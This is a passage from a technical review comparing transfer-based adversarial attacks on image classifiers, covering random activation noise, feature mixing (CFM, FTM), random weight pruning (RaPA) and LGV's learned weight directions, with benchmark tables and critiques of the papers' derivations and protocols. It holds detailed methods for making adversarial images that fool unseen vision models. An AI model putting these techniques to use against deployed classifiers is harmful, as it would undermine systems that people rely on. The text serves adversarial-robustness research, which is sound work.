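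| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, no guide | 11.70 | 27.46 | 48.35 |
| Guide learned from a first attack | 30.59 | 63.38 | 88.57 |
| Guide from random pixel perturbations | 6.75 | 21.25 | 51.14 |
| Guide from random activation perturbations | 4.15 | 12.26 | 34.97 |

The learned guide more than doubles the transfer rate of I-FGSM at 8/255, while both random guides do worse than I-FGSM. Guides from random activations are the worst at every budget, and at 8/255 they fool even the surrogate only 68 per cent of the time. (At 16/255 the guide from random pixels slightly beats I-FGSM, so the failure is not complete.)

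At 8/255, random guides transferred worse than I-FGSM even though they moved the activations further, by an average of 2,078 units compared with 1,921. They fail because the layer has so many dimensions. The chosen layer of a ResNet-50 has about 200,000 outputs, and a random direction in a space that large is almost at right angles to any particular useful one, with a typical cosine of about 1/450. Ten random samples therefore give the regression very little useful information. Perturbing the pixels works somewhat better because the lower layers turn the noise into activations that an actual image can produce.

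These results are compatible with FAUG because the randomness has a different role. Write $b$ for the rest of the network, $\ell$ for its loss and $A$ for the derivatives of $a$ with respect to the pixels. The two attacks follow

$$\nabla_x\,\ell\left(b(a(x)+e_k),\,y\right) \quad\text{and}\quad A^{\top}w.$$

FAUG's formula, on the left, contains the true label $y$, and only the surrogate varies between draws. Averaging over the draws gives the gradient of a smoothed loss. The formula on the right does not contain the label, which can affect the attack only through what the regression learned. If $w$ were purely random, redrawing it at each step would not help either, because the average step before taking signs would be zero.

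A random guide is more like the gradient noise of 2022, but it replaces the loss with a nearly random linear function of the activations, whereas gradient noise only adds a random linear term to the loss.

Randomness can still help this kind of attack when it produces variety among informative directions. Guo and colleagues ran the first attack ten times from random starting points and fitted one guide to all the results. With the best type of regression, this raised the average at 8/255 from 64.01 to 66.14 per cent.

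### Shuffling activations

An attacker can also disturb a layer by rearranging its values instead of adding noise to them. *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks* (Wu and Luo, 2025) does this in some of a layer's channels at each step. One version shuffles all positions in a channel, and the other swaps each value with one of its four neighbours.

They attacked a ResNet-50 on 5,000 images, with a budget of 8/255, 50 steps and no momentum, and averaged five runs. The 14 targets included four transformers and three MLPs, networks that use fully connected layers instead of convolutions or attention. The table groups the transfer rates by type of target. (These averages come from the paper's individual rates, which its own average column does not match.)

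| Attack | 7 convolutional networks | 4 transformers | 3 MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 34.3 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Random resizing | 55.4 | 11.0 | 15.3 |
| Full shuffle | 50.1 | 16.1 | 19.0 |
| Neighbour swap | 60.4 | 25.5 | 30.8 |

Swapping neighbours multiplies the transfer rate to the transformers by six, although three in four images still fail to transfer. Adding it to random resizing raises the transfer rate over all 14 targets from 34.1 to 50.6 per cent. The extra running time is negligible.

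Wu and Luo argue that permutation links distant parts of the image, which makes a convolutional network behave more like a transformer. Their results don't fit this explanation well. The full shuffle creates far longer links than the neighbour swap, which moves a value by only a few pixels of the original image, but the shuffle transfers worse. It also works only when it affects a small share of channels (6 per cent on average at the chosen settings, against 30 per cent for the swap). A simpler explanation is that swapping neighbours varies the surrogate considerably while leaving its features recognisable.

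Unlike FAUG's Gaussian noise, the swap also gave steady gains wherever Wu and Luo placed it in the network. Rearranging values leaves their scale unchanged, so the attacker doesn't have to tune a noise strength to each layer. This weakly supports the suspicion that FAUG worked badly in some layers because they received too much noise. Wu and Luo measured these effects on the same 14 targets as their main results, so their settings too may be better than a real attacker could find.

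Like dropout, a permutation is equivalent to a change of weights: if the next layer multiplies its input by $W$ and $P$ is the permutation, then $W(Pa) = (WP)a$. (In a convolutional layer, the rearranged weights would differ from one position to another.)

### The 2022 claim applied to activations

The claim that random perturbations of features do not help transfer is false if "features" means activations. Gaussian noise in a suitable layer improved transfer for every pair of networks in the FAUG experiment, and random attention weights and neighbour swaps gave larger gains in other set-ups. The claim does hold for a random direction used in place of the loss, and for noise that is too strong for its layer. It may also hold for some adversarially trained surrogates. None of FAUG's eight surrogates were adversarially trained, and Jiang and Chen found that random resizing harmed transfer from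 surrogates that were. Activation noise might have the same effect.

Whether noise works better in activations or in weights is harder to determine. FAUG raised the success rate of attacks from ResNet-50 by a relative 11 per cent, compared with 25 to 41 per cent for RD. But FAUG started from a stronger attack with four times the budget, and that attack already succeeded close to 90 per cent of the time on several targets. A fair test would run both methods on the same surrogate, scale the activation noise to each layer, and tune each method on images and targets not used in the comparison.

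## Random weight pruning compared with random feature mixing

The closest thing to a direct comparison of random weights and random features comes from targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Untargeted attacks now succeed too often to separate the best methods. In *RaPA*, Su, Li and colleagues found that an attack that mixes features at random fooled 16 networks an average of 98.2 per cent of the time when any wrong label counted, and 66.1 per cent when the attack had to produce a chosen label.

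### One chosen label

A targeted attack has to move the image out of its true class and into a chosen one, and networks differ a good deal in where their class boundaries lie. Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, add that two images can belong to the same class because of different features. An attack that strengthens only a few of the surrogate's features for the chosen class fails on any target model whose scores barely depend on them.

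The attacks compared here minimize the logit loss $-s_t$, where $s_t$ is the surrogate's raw score for the target label. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks once the surrogate assigns that label a high probability, but the gradient of the logit loss does not, so the attack can usefully run for hundreds of steps. Experiments usually use 1,000 ImageNet-style images, each assigned a wrong label as its target, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and at least 300 steps. Most of the attacks also use momentum, a blurred gradient and random resizing of the image.

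### Mixing in the features of clean images

Clean Feature Mixup, or CFM, is the attack that Byun and colleagues built. It runs a batch of clean images through the surrogate once and stores the outputs of its deeper layers. At every later step, each of those layers has a 10 per cent chance of mixing its current output $f$ with a stored one:

$$f' = (1-\alpha)f + \alpha f^{c}.$$

The stored features $f^c$ come from a random image in the batch, which may be the attacked image itself. The ratio α is a fresh random number between 0 and 0.75 for each channel.

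When the stored features are the image's own, the formula becomes $f' = f^c + (1-\alpha)(f - f^c)$. Mixing then directly opposes the attack, removing on average 37.5 per cent of $f - f^c$, the change the attack has made at that layer. Features from another image instead pull the mixed features towards that image's class. CFM randomises the layer, the mixing strength and the choice of image, but it takes its directions from real images, so the disturbance is much less arbitrary than the Gaussian noise in FAUG.

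With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, average success on ten convolutional networks (including the surrogate) rose from 49.4 to 74.6 per cent. With Inception v3 it rose from 14.2 to 39.2 per cent. Computing time per image rose from 3.29 to 3.72 seconds on the ResNet-50, so extra computation explains very little of the gain.

Byun and colleagues also tested variants of the method, using an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and ten difficult targets. The full method had an average success rate of 61.9 per cent. Mixing in only the image's own clean features gave 55.7 per cent, while mixing in features of other images that were also under attack gave 59.2 per cent. Variety between images seems to matter more than whether the features are clean. They did not test Gaussian noise of the same size, so it's unclear how much using real features adds.

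*Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (Liang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) extends CFM with a learned disturbance. The attack, FTM, shifts a layer's output by 1 per cent of its length before the mixing. A single backward pass gives the gradients for both the image and the shift. The attack then updates the image to lower the loss and the shift to raise it, and carries the shift over to the next step.

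With ResNet-50 as the source model, the learned shift raised average attack success from 74.6 to 77.4 per cent on the convolutional networks and from 21.8 to 26.7 per cent on five transformers. A version that attacks two disturbed copies at every step reached 79.5 and 29.8 per cent but took almost twice as long. With Inception v3 as the source, the learned shift added 3.2 points on the convolutional networks and the second copy added 8.8, so doubling the computation helped more than the learning did.

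Feature mixing greatly reduces the surrogate's accuracy. In replies to reviewers, Liang and colleagues reported that the disturbed network classified 51.9 per cent of clean images correctly at the standard setting, compared with 79.8 per cent with the learned shifts alone. The weight noise in RD left accuracy almost unchanged. A targeted attack can evidently work well with a badly impaired surrogate, at least when the impairment changes at every step.

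### Deleting weights at random

For each gradient it computes, Random Parameter Pruning (RaPA) sets each weight in certain layers to zero with probability $p$, then restores the weights. By default, it prunes only the fully connected and normalisation layers. The probability is 0.05 for a ResNet-50 and 0.01 for a vision transformer.

In a ResNet-50, that choice means that deleting one weight can remove a whole channel of features. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each channel to a value $u$ and outputs $\gamma u + \beta$. If the attack deletes $\gamma$, the output is the constant $\beta$, and the channel no longer carries any information about the image. The network has 26,560 of these channels, and an average draw switches off about 1,330 of them.

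Nearly all of RaPA's benefit on the ResNet-50 surrogate comes from pruning the normalisation layers. Pruning these layers alone gave an average attack success rate of 72.1 per cent across 16 networks, and adding the fully connected layer raised it only to 72.4. Pruning only the fully connected layer gave 41.1 per cent, no better than the 42.0 per cent from random resizing without pruning. The strongest "weight" attack on a ResNet-50 is therefore mostly a form of channel dropout. Ordinary weights also matter, since pruning only the convolutional weights, which make up over nine-tenths of the network, gave 65.1 per cent. On the vision transformer, pruning the fully connected layers did better than pruning the normalisation layers (63.9 against 58.6 per cent).

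### Do attacks rely on too few weights?

Su and colleagues arrived at random pruning by testing how much adversarial examples depend on particular weights in the surrogate. They scored each weight's importance to a finished example by the estimated change in loss without that weight, deleted the most important 0.5 per cent from the surrogate, and tested the example again. Before the deletion, every attack succeeded on the surrogate at least 98 per cent of the time. Deleting the least important 0.5 per cent made practically no difference.

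The table shows the results alongside the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly importance is spread (0 means perfectly even), and the average success rate over the 16 networks. For most attacks, the average is calculated from the paper's individual rates.

| Attack | Success on surrogate after deletion, % | Gini coefficient | Average success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing (DI) | 16.0 | 0.32 | 26.8 |
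| Rendering on random 3D objects (ODI) | 19.9 | 0.33 | 56.5 |
| Resizing at every step (RDI) | 28.6 | 0.30 | 42.0 |
| Mixing in other images' pixels (Admix) | 29.9 | 0.12 | 52.2 |
| Scaled copies of the image (SI) | 31.9 | 0.21 | 52.4 |
| Shuffling and rotating blocks (BSR) | 36.7 | 0.25 | 53.6 |
| CFM | 51.3 | 0.19 | 66.1 |
| RaPA | 64.5 | 0.08 | 72.4 |

RaPA's 64.5 per cent is weak evidence because RaPA optimises its adversarial examples on networks with missing weights. CFM's 51.3 per cent is more informative because CFM removes no weights. Some of the drop must also come from damage to the surrogate, and the paper does not report the pruned networks' accuracy.

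In these figures, more even reliance does not consistently go with better transfer. Admix spreads importance more evenly than CFM but transfers 14 points worse, and ODI spreads it least evenly of all but has the third-best transfer. How well an attack survives the deletion correlates somewhat better with transfer, though ODI is an exception there too.

Another problem with the Gini coefficients is that Su and colleagues compute them from exponentiated importances. Two weights with importances of 5 and 0.05 then have a coefficient of 0.49, while two with importances of 0.01 and 0.0001 have a coefficient of 0.002, although the ratio is 100 to 1 in both cases. A low coefficient may simply mean that all the importances are small.

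If heavy reliance on a few weights limits transfer, removing those weights during the attack should help. When Su and colleagues tried this, masking the top 0.001 per cent of weights at each step gave an average of 38.9 per cent, the top 0.1 per cent gave 27.7 and the top 1 per cent gave 0.2, all below the 42.0 of random resizing. They attribute this to damage to the surrogate, which is plausible for the larger shares but less so for the smallest.

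Other groups had already drawn the opposite conclusion about which weights to delete. Wang, Wu and Chen (2022), in *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning*, argued that targeted attacks need a surrogate in good condition, so its important weights should be protected. At each step, they deleted a random half of the smallest 70 per cent of the weights. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Better Transferability via Masking Unimportant Parameters* (2023) likewise masks weights with a low importance score. In RaPA's own tests, these methods averaged 48.0 and 57.3 per cent, well below RaPA but clearly above 42.0. Variety among the surrogates can explain a gain from deleting unimportant weights, but over-reliance on important weights hardly can.

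### The regulariser

The theoretical argument in *RaPA* is a second-order expansion of the average loss over random deletions. With θ for the weights and $M$ for the random mask of zeros and ones,

$$\mathbb{E}_M\left[L(M\odot\theta)\right] \approx L(\theta) + \frac{p(1-p)}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_i^2}.$$

Su and colleagues interpret the sum as a penalty that evens out the importance of the weights, but their derivation drops a term as large as the one it keeps. Deleting each weight with probability $p$ lowers its average value by $p\theta_i$, which changes the loss by about $-p\sum_i\theta_i\,\partial L/\partial\theta_i$. They set this change to zero because $p$ is small, but the penalty they keep is also proportional to $p$. For a score $wa$ with a single weight $w$, deleting $w$ 5 per cent of the time gives an average score of $0.95wa$, while the formula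 gives $wa$.

The formula is correct to second order if the expansion starts from $(1-p)\theta$, a surrogate whose selected weights are shrunk by 5 per cent. This shrinkage is not random and might affect transfer by itself. According to the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, the SASD-WS attack rescales the surrogate's weights to imitate an ensemble of pruned networks. Running RaPA's base attack with the selected weights multiplied by 0.95 would show how much of the gain comes from shrinking them.

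Even after this correction, the penalty reduces total importance without spreading it more evenly, since importances of 10 and 0 give the same penalty as 5 and 5. In a ReLU network, the penalty may also be zero locally. The logit loss is a score with its sign reversed, and such scores are linear in each weight until a unit switches on or off, so all the second derivatives in the sum are zero. Pruning must then act through units that switch, or through pairs of weights deleted together. The derivation leaves out both, so the formula doesn't explain the attack's results, though this doesn't count against them.

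### RaPA against the feature attacks

In the main comparisons, every attack used 1,000 steps with five gradients per step. Averages are percentages, and those over the ten convolutional networks count the surrogate when it is one of the ten. The six transformers include CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text.

| Surrogate and targets | Ghost Networks | CFM | FTM | RaPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
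| ResNet-50 to 10 convolutional | – | 86.5 | – | 89.0 |
| ResNet-50 to 6 transformers | – | 32.2 | 33.3 | 45.0 |
| ResNet-50 to all 16 | 29.7 | 66.1 | – | 72.4 |
| DenseNet-121 to 10 convolutional | – | 75.6 | – | 86.0 |
| DenseNet-121 to 6 transformers | – | 22.3 | 22.8 | 40.3 |
| Inception v3 to 10 convolutional | – | 54.9 | – | 68.0 |
| Inception v3 to 6 transformers | – | 19.2 | – | 27.8 |
| ViT to 10 convolutional | – | 40.1 | – | 51.2 |

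When attacks transfer from ResNet-50 to the transformers, RaPA leads FTM by 11.7 points. The paper's abstract gives this as RaPA's largest lead, but the lead from DenseNet-121 is 17.5 points.

RaPA's lead over feature mixing depends heavily on the set-up. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images, RaPA beat FTM by only 4.0 points when attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to the transformers. With five surrogates at once, its lead over CFM on transformers shrank from 12.8 points to 2.6. The lead grew with large recent surrogates. With ConvNeXtV2-L (2023) as the surrogate, RaPA averaged 56.7 per cent on transformers and CFM averaged 28.4 per cent.

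Some of the baselines that Su and colleagues tested look weaker than they should. For attacks transferred from a vision transformer to convolutional networks on ImageNet-V2, they measured success rates of 20.3 per cent for FTM and 56.6 per cent for CFM. Liang and colleagues had found FTM slightly ahead of CFM when transferring from a vision transformer, at 37.7 per cent against 35.5, so the low figure for FTM probably reflects Su and colleagues' implementation or its settings.

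The Ghost Networks result is doubtful for the same reason. Su and colleagues combined it with resizing at every step, but the combination scored 29.7 per cent, far below the 42.0 per cent for resizing alone. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), adding Ghost Networks to momentum, blurring and resizing raised targeted success from 74.9 to 85.9 per cent on DenseNet-121 and from 10.9 to 24.9 per cent on Inception v3. Random changes to skip connections can therefore help targeted attacks from a ResNet-50.

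### How much comes from the extra gradients

RaPA needs a lot of computation to outperform CFM. Su and colleagues varied the number of steps and gradients per step in attacks from a ResNet-50. The table shows average success over the 16 networks, in per cent.

| Steps × gradients per step | Resizing only | CFM | RaPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 37.5 | 59.2 | 54.5 |
| 500 × 5 | 41.2 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
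| 1,500 × 10 | 41.6 | 67.0 | 74.2 |

With 300 gradients per image, feature mixing adds 21.7 points to the resizing baseline and random pruning adds 17.0. With 15,000 gradients, mixing adds 25.4 points and pruning adds 32.6. Random pruning improves transfer in both cases, but it beats feature mixing only when the attacker can average many gradients. Resizing alone gains just 4.1 points from fifty times the computation, so extra gradients help little without a strong source of variety.

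Input transformations also contribute to the final score. Before any pruning, resizing the input at every step rather than only at some steps, and then restoring its original size, raised the average from 26.8 to 42.0 per cent.

None of the papers on RaPA, CFM and FTM reports an ablation against Gaussian weight noise or ordinary dropout. The right Gaussian control for RaPA would match the mean and standard deviation of each weight under random deletion, which at $p = 0.05$ are $0.95\theta_i$ and about $0.22|\theta_i|$. The two perturbations would then have the same second-order expansion, so any remaining difference in transfer would come from deletion itself. For feature mixing, the matching control would be channel dropout, which I expect would be hard to distinguish from pruning the $\gamma$ weights in a ResNet-50.

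### Weight and feature attacks under one protocol

The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues compares many attacks under common settings, but its tables omit RaPA, FTM and plain Gaussian weight noise. For untargeted attacks from a ResNet-50, it averages success rates over the surrogate, seven other networks and five defences. Momentum alone scores 38.3 per cent, masking unimportant weights 46.6, FAUG 49.2, random mixing of high-level features 49.4 and random resizing of the image 49.6. Without retraining, the weight and feature methods therefore score within three percentage points of one another, and none scores higher than resizing.

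Attacks that fine-tune the surrogate and sample its weights score much higher, with LGV at 58.8 and the Bayesian attack of Li and colleagues at 74.1. Ghost Networks scores 43.9. The review lists these three under attacks that use four surrogates at once, so their scores may not be comparable with the others. But Ghost Networks reached only 77.4 per cent on VGG-16, supposedly one of the four surrogates, which suggests that it used only one.

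The next table shows the review's rates for targeted attacks, averaged over three convolutional targets and four that are wholly or partly transformers. The averages exclude the surrogate and the defences.

| Attack | What it changes | Convolutional, % | Transformers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit attack | the loss | 19.6 | 10.8 |
| CFM | features, at random | 54.7 | 42.4 |
| Bayesian attack | weights, by fine-tuning and sampling | 69.8 | 40.7 |
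| SASD-WS | weights, by retraining and rescaling | 76.0 | 38.0 |
| L2T | the image, by learned combinations of transformations | 82.8 | 73.7 |

The two weight methods lead CFM by 15 to 21 points on convolutional targets and trail it slightly on transformers. But both weight methods retrain the surrogate and CFM does not, so the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of random weights alone. L2T, which changes neither weights nor features directly, outperforms all three.

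### What a fair comparison must hold equal

CFM's measured success rate varies widely with the test protocol. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, a VGG-16 target and a perturbation budget of 16/255, it succeeded 84.7 per cent of the time in the original paper, 89.5 per cent in RaPA's tests and 54.2 per cent in the review. The last two differ by 35 points, several times RaPA's average lead over CFM. The review used smaller images and a smaller step, and it recommends newer ResNet weights that are more robust, which may account for some of the gap. A comparison therefore has to use the same surrogate weights, image size, base attack and perturbation budget. Wang and colleagues also recommend saving the adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, since rounding the pixel values can change the result.

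A fair comparison should give each method the same number of gradients per step and the same number of steps. It should preferably be repeated with several gradient budgets, because the ranking of CFM and RaPA reverses between 300 and 2,500 gradients. It should also count the computation used for fine-tuning and for recomputing normalisation statistics.

Tuning is harder to equalise. In Su and colleagues' results, the deletion probability they use for ResNet-50 is the one that gives RaPA its highest average over the 16 test networks. Byun and colleagues also searched over CFM's settings on target networks, but with one gradient per step. If the RaPA comparison reused those settings with five gradients per step, it favoured RaPA. The advantage is probably modest, since RaPA stayed at least 2 points ahead of the other attacks for any deletion probability between 0.03 and 0.07. A fair comparison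 would give every method the same number of tuning trials, on images and networks not used for testing.

Every method should be tested on the same targets, and the averages should exclude the surrogate, where all these attacks succeed nearly every time. Convolutional and transformer targets also need separate averages, because in the review the ranking of the weight and feature methods differs between the two groups.

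## Random directions, learned directions and the flatness of the loss

RD moves the surrogate's weights in random directions. LGV, the next attack by Gubri and colleagues, takes its directions from training and transfers far better. To find out why, they compared random and learned directions around the same networks.

### How LGV collects its weights

The attacker starts from an ordinary trained ResNet-50 and trains it for ten more epochs (passes over the training data). The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, stays at 0.05, half its value at the start of the original training. This is much higher than the rate at which training normally ends, so the weights keep changing instead of settling. The attacker saves them four times per epoch, which gives 40 networks. The extra epochs take under 8 per cent of the computation used for the original training.

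The attack is I-FGSM, except that the attacker computes each step's single gradient on a different network. The attacker shuffles the 40 networks and goes through them in order, starting again from the first when they run out.

The learning rate has to be high but not extreme. At 0.05, the training loss rises from 0.95 to 3.1 during the first extra epochs, which Gubri and colleagues interpret as the weights leaving the minimum they started in. Rates between 0.01 and 0.1 work well. At a rate of 1, training becomes chaotic, and transfer to another ResNet-50 falls from 95 to 9 per cent.

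Averaging the 40 sets of weights gives one more network, LGV-SWA, where SWA stands for stochastic weight averaging. To first order, attacking this network is the same as attacking all 40 at once. By the expansion already used for weight noise, the gradient of network $k$, with weights $w_k$, is the gradient at the average $\bar w$ plus $J(w_k - \bar w)$. The deviations $w_k - \bar w$ sum to zero, so the 40 gradients average to the gradient at $\bar w$. Gubri and colleagues use this to justify treating LGV-SWA as a stand-in for the whole set.

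### Which directions help

The table gives transfer rates in per cent under the L-infinity budget of 4/255, for the most similar target and the hardest one.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 45.3 | 5.3 |
| Original network with isotropic noise (RD) | 60.6 | 6.6 |
| LGV-SWA | 84.9 | 12.2 |
| LGV-SWA with isotropic noise | 90.2 | 13.5 |
| LGV | 95.4 | 25.3 |
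| LGV-SWA with random directions from LGV's subspace | 96.0 | 23.5 |

Moving to a better centre accounts for most of the improvement on ResNet-50, where LGV-SWA alone provides 39.6 of LGV's 50.1 points. On Inception v3 it provides only 6.9 of 20.0, and the other 13.1 come from attacking the 40 separate networks instead of their average. ResNet-50 has little room for improvement above 85 per cent, which exaggerates the contrast. But the gap between LGV and LGV-SWA is over 25 points on DenseNet-201, VGG19 and Inception v1, so the first-order approximation leaves out a large part of what makes LGV effective.

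Adding isotropic noise to the LGV-SWA weights also helps, by an average of 6.9 points over the eight targets and both budgets. The best standard deviation is 0.01, twice the value for the original network, so the weights can move about 50 units before the network deteriorates too much. But LGV beats this noisy version on every target at both budgets, by 16.1 points on average. Both attacks use networks centred on the same weights and switch between them from step to step, so LGV's advantage must come from where its networks lie around that centre.

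The last row of the table combines random and learned directions. LGV's 40 deviations span a subspace of at most 39 dimensions, in a weight space of 25.6 million. Gubri and colleagues sampled new networks from that subspace by summing the deviations with random Gaussian coefficients. Taken literally, their formula would put these networks about six times as far from the centre as the LGV networks, so the code presumably rescales them. The new networks transferred nearly as well as LGV's own, averaging 1.45 points lower. An attacker can therefore choose directions at random with little loss of transferability, provided they stay inside the subspace spanned by LGV's deviations.

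The group then asked which directions in the subspace matter most. Principal component analysis replaces the deviations with perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the weights varied along each during the extra training. The group kept only the first few, then gradually added the rest. Against the ResNet-50 target, transfer rose almost in proportion to the share of the variance kept. Against Inception v3, each direction added about the same amount, however little the weights had varied along it. DenseNet-201 and VGG19 fell in between. The variance along a direction therefore predicts its value well against a similar network but poorly against a dissimilar one. Even against Inception v3, the subspace as a whole beats isotropic noise around the same centre by about ten points.

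### Transplanting the directions

If the subspace were useful only around the network that produced it, it would show little about transfer in general. Gubri and colleagues therefore ran LGV on a second, independently trained ResNet-50, took its deviations, and added them to the original weights $w_0$ of the first:

$$w_0 + \gamma\,(w'_k - \bar w').$$

Halved in size (γ = 0.5), the transplanted deviations beat isotropic noise around $w_0$ by 10.0 points on average over both budgets. Under the L-infinity budget, they raised the success rate from 60.8 to 73.3 per cent on ResNet-50 and from 6.8 to 9.6 per cent on Inception v3. The halving is essential because the original network tolerates less movement than LGV-SWA, and using the full-size deviations lowered the success rate by an average of 32.8 points compared with the halved ones.

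The group also moved the second network's deviations to the first network's LGV-SWA, where they did 8.6 points better than isotropic noise and 7.5 points worse than the first network's own deviations. So a little over half of the advantage of learned directions over isotropic noise remains after the move, and the rest is specific to the network on which the directions were learned.

It is a bit surprising that any of the gain survives the transplant. Two networks trained from different random starts generally have their hidden units in different orders, so there is no reason to expect that changing a particular weight would have the same effect in both. A coarser pattern could carry over more easily, such as how much the weights in each layer vary during training, or how much normalisation weights vary compared with convolutional ones. Isotropic noise lacks these differences. The SWAG experiments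 of Li and colleagues are compatible with this explanation, since a separate variance for each weight was enough. A simple test would be to shuffle the transplanted values within each layer before adding them. If most of the 10 points remained, the gain would come mainly from the amount of noise in each layer, and attackers could get it without collecting directions.

### Measuring flatness

Gubri and colleagues attribute the better centre's advantage to its flatness, which they measure with the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the sharpest direction, and the trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Near a minimum, moving a distance $r$ in a direction with curvature $c$ raises the loss by about $cr^2/2$.

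| Network | Largest eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 558 | 16,258 |
| Single LGV networks | 168 | 4,295 |
| LGV-SWA | 30 | 1,837 |

Moving 0.1 units in the sharpest direction would raise the original network's loss by about 2.8 and that of LGV-SWA by 0.15. The loss curves far less in random directions. Dividing the original network's trace by its 25.6 million weights gives an average curvature of only 0.0006, which is why RD can move the weights 25 units without harm. When the weights move 100 units in a random direction, single LGV networks again fall between the original network and LGV-SWA. Their loss rises by 1.12 on average, compared with 0.40 for LGV-SWA.

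These measures depend on the size of the weights. In a layer followed by batch normalisation, doubling every weight divides the curvature in those weights by four but leaves the network's outputs and input gradients practically unchanged, so an attack on it would produce the same image. Flatness measured this way therefore cannot be a direct cause of transfer, only a sign of something else that changes with it. Still, the difference between 558 and 30 is too large to attribute to scale alone, which would require the weights to be more than four times as large in LGV-SWA.

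### The misalignment hypothesis

The argument from flat weights to better transfer has four premises:

1. LGV's extra training takes the surrogate to a flatter region of weight space.
2. A surrogate with flat weights produces flat adversarial examples, meaning that its loss stays high when the pixels move a little.
3. The target's loss, as a function of the image, looks like the surrogate's loss shifted sideways.
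4. A shift costs little on a broad peak and a lot on a narrow one.

Suppose the surrogate's loss has a narrow peak, $6 - 4u^2$, and elsewhere a broad one, $5 - 0.5u^2$, where $u$ is the distance from the top. An attack on the surrogate alone favors the narrow peak because it is higher. If the target's loss is the same surface shifted by 1, the image at the surrogate's narrow peak has a loss of 2 on the target, and the image at the broad peak has a loss of 4.5.

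The measurements above support the first premise. To test the second, Gubri and colleagues plotted the loss, averaged over 500 images, on a plane through the clean image and two adversarial examples, one made on LGV and one on the original network. The loss had a very sharp peak for the original network and a broad one for LGV. In plots for other pairs of surrogates, LGV-SWA was flatter than a single LGV network, which was flatter than the original, the same order as in weight space. Even RD made the loss around the examples slightly flatter. However, each plot shows only two of the 150,528 dimensions of pixel space, and the attacks determined which two.

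Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, give different evidence for the second premise. They measured the lengths of the loss gradients with respect to the pixels and the weights for many images and found a correlation of 0.93. Much of this correlation may be trivial, because by the chain rule both gradients contain the derivative of the loss with respect to the class scores. This derivative is small when the network is confident and right and large when it is wrong, so the two lengths would rise and fall together from image to image in any network. The correlation does not show that a network whose loss is flatter in the weights also has a flatter loss in the pixels.

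The third premise is the hardest to defend. On the same planes, Gubri and colleagues found that LGV and the ResNet-50 target had similar contours, offset from each other. Chen and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect this. For any given image, a small change in the weights has nearly the same effect on the output as some small change in the pixels. If a target's weights were close to the surrogate's, the target would therefore look like a shifted surrogate, at least at that image. But the weights of real targets are not close to the surrogate's, and many targets have a different architecture.

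The idea of a shifted copy also does not easily explain why the ResNet-50 target's loss looks so smooth on these planes. The target is an ordinary trained network, so its loss should be about as sharp as the original surrogate's, but it resembles the much smoother loss of LGV. More likely, ordinary networks share broad features of the loss, and each adds narrow peaks of its own. The planes pass through the original surrogate's own peak but not through the target's. If so, no shift is needed to explain the results, and LGV works by removing the surrogate's own peaks, much as averaging over pixel noise removes a ripple from a slope.

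### Flat networks that transfer poorly

Single LGV networks are the main evidence against flatness as a full explanation. When Gubri and colleagues attacked them one at a time, none was consistently better than the original network, and the original usually transferred better. They should have been better surrogates, because they satisfy the first two premises. The largest eigenvalue of their Hessian is less than a third of the original network's, the trace is about a quarter as large, and the loss is also flatter around the adversarial examples made on them.

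One possible explanation is the networks' lower accuracy. The 40 networks together classify 70.83 per cent of test images correctly, against 76.14 per cent for the original, and a single one is probably less accurate still. Training at a high learning rate leaves each network with its own errors, which may reduce transfer more than the flatness improves it. Averaging the weights, or changing networks at every step, would cancel much of the effect of these errors.

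The flattest single network is not always the best surrogate. Gubri and colleagues tested networks on the straight line between LGV-SWA and the original network. For targets in the ResNet family, the best surrogate lay between 15 and 54 per cent of the way back towards the original. The loss on ordinary images still looked flat there, so they see no contradiction, but something other than flatness must explain why some points in that region make better surrogates than others.

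The LGV paper concludes that the attack needs the whole subspace. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* gives this some theoretical support. It derives an upper bound on the error in transfer from a set of surrogates. The bound gets tighter when the surrogates are more numerous, more diverse or, if the attack overfits, less complex. The paper also identifies a trade-off between making the set very diverse and making it easy to attack. LGV's 40 networks are more diverse than one average network, and each is flatter than the original, which may be why they do well as a set.

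### Training the surrogate to be flat

A more direct test is to train for flatness from the start and see whether transfer improves. *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) began with the known but puzzling observation that a surrogate often transfers better if the attacker stops training it early. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 50 and 100. For each of ten targets, transfer peaked between epochs 51 and 55, just after the first cut. The largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian dropped sharply at the same time, then rose slowly as transfer declined.

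When they moved the learning rate cut to another epoch, the peak in transfer moved with it. This shows that the learning rate drives transfer, but not that it does so through sharpness, because the cut also changes many other things about a network, including its accuracy.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) acts on sharpness more directly. Like the fine-tuning of Li and colleagues, it trains the network against the worst nearby weights, here those within a distance ρ. The usual ρ is 0.05, but the best surrogates needed 0.3 or 0.4 (*Going Further* gives both values). The table shows average transfer (%) over ten targets at a budget of 4/255.

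| Training of the ResNet-50 surrogate | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to the end | 17.81 | 56.06 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 19.97 | 70.16 |
| Averaged weights from late training | 20.83 | 60.26 |
| SAM with a large ρ | 48.75 | 85.50 |
| Adversarial training with tiny perturbations | 49.74 | 62.45 |

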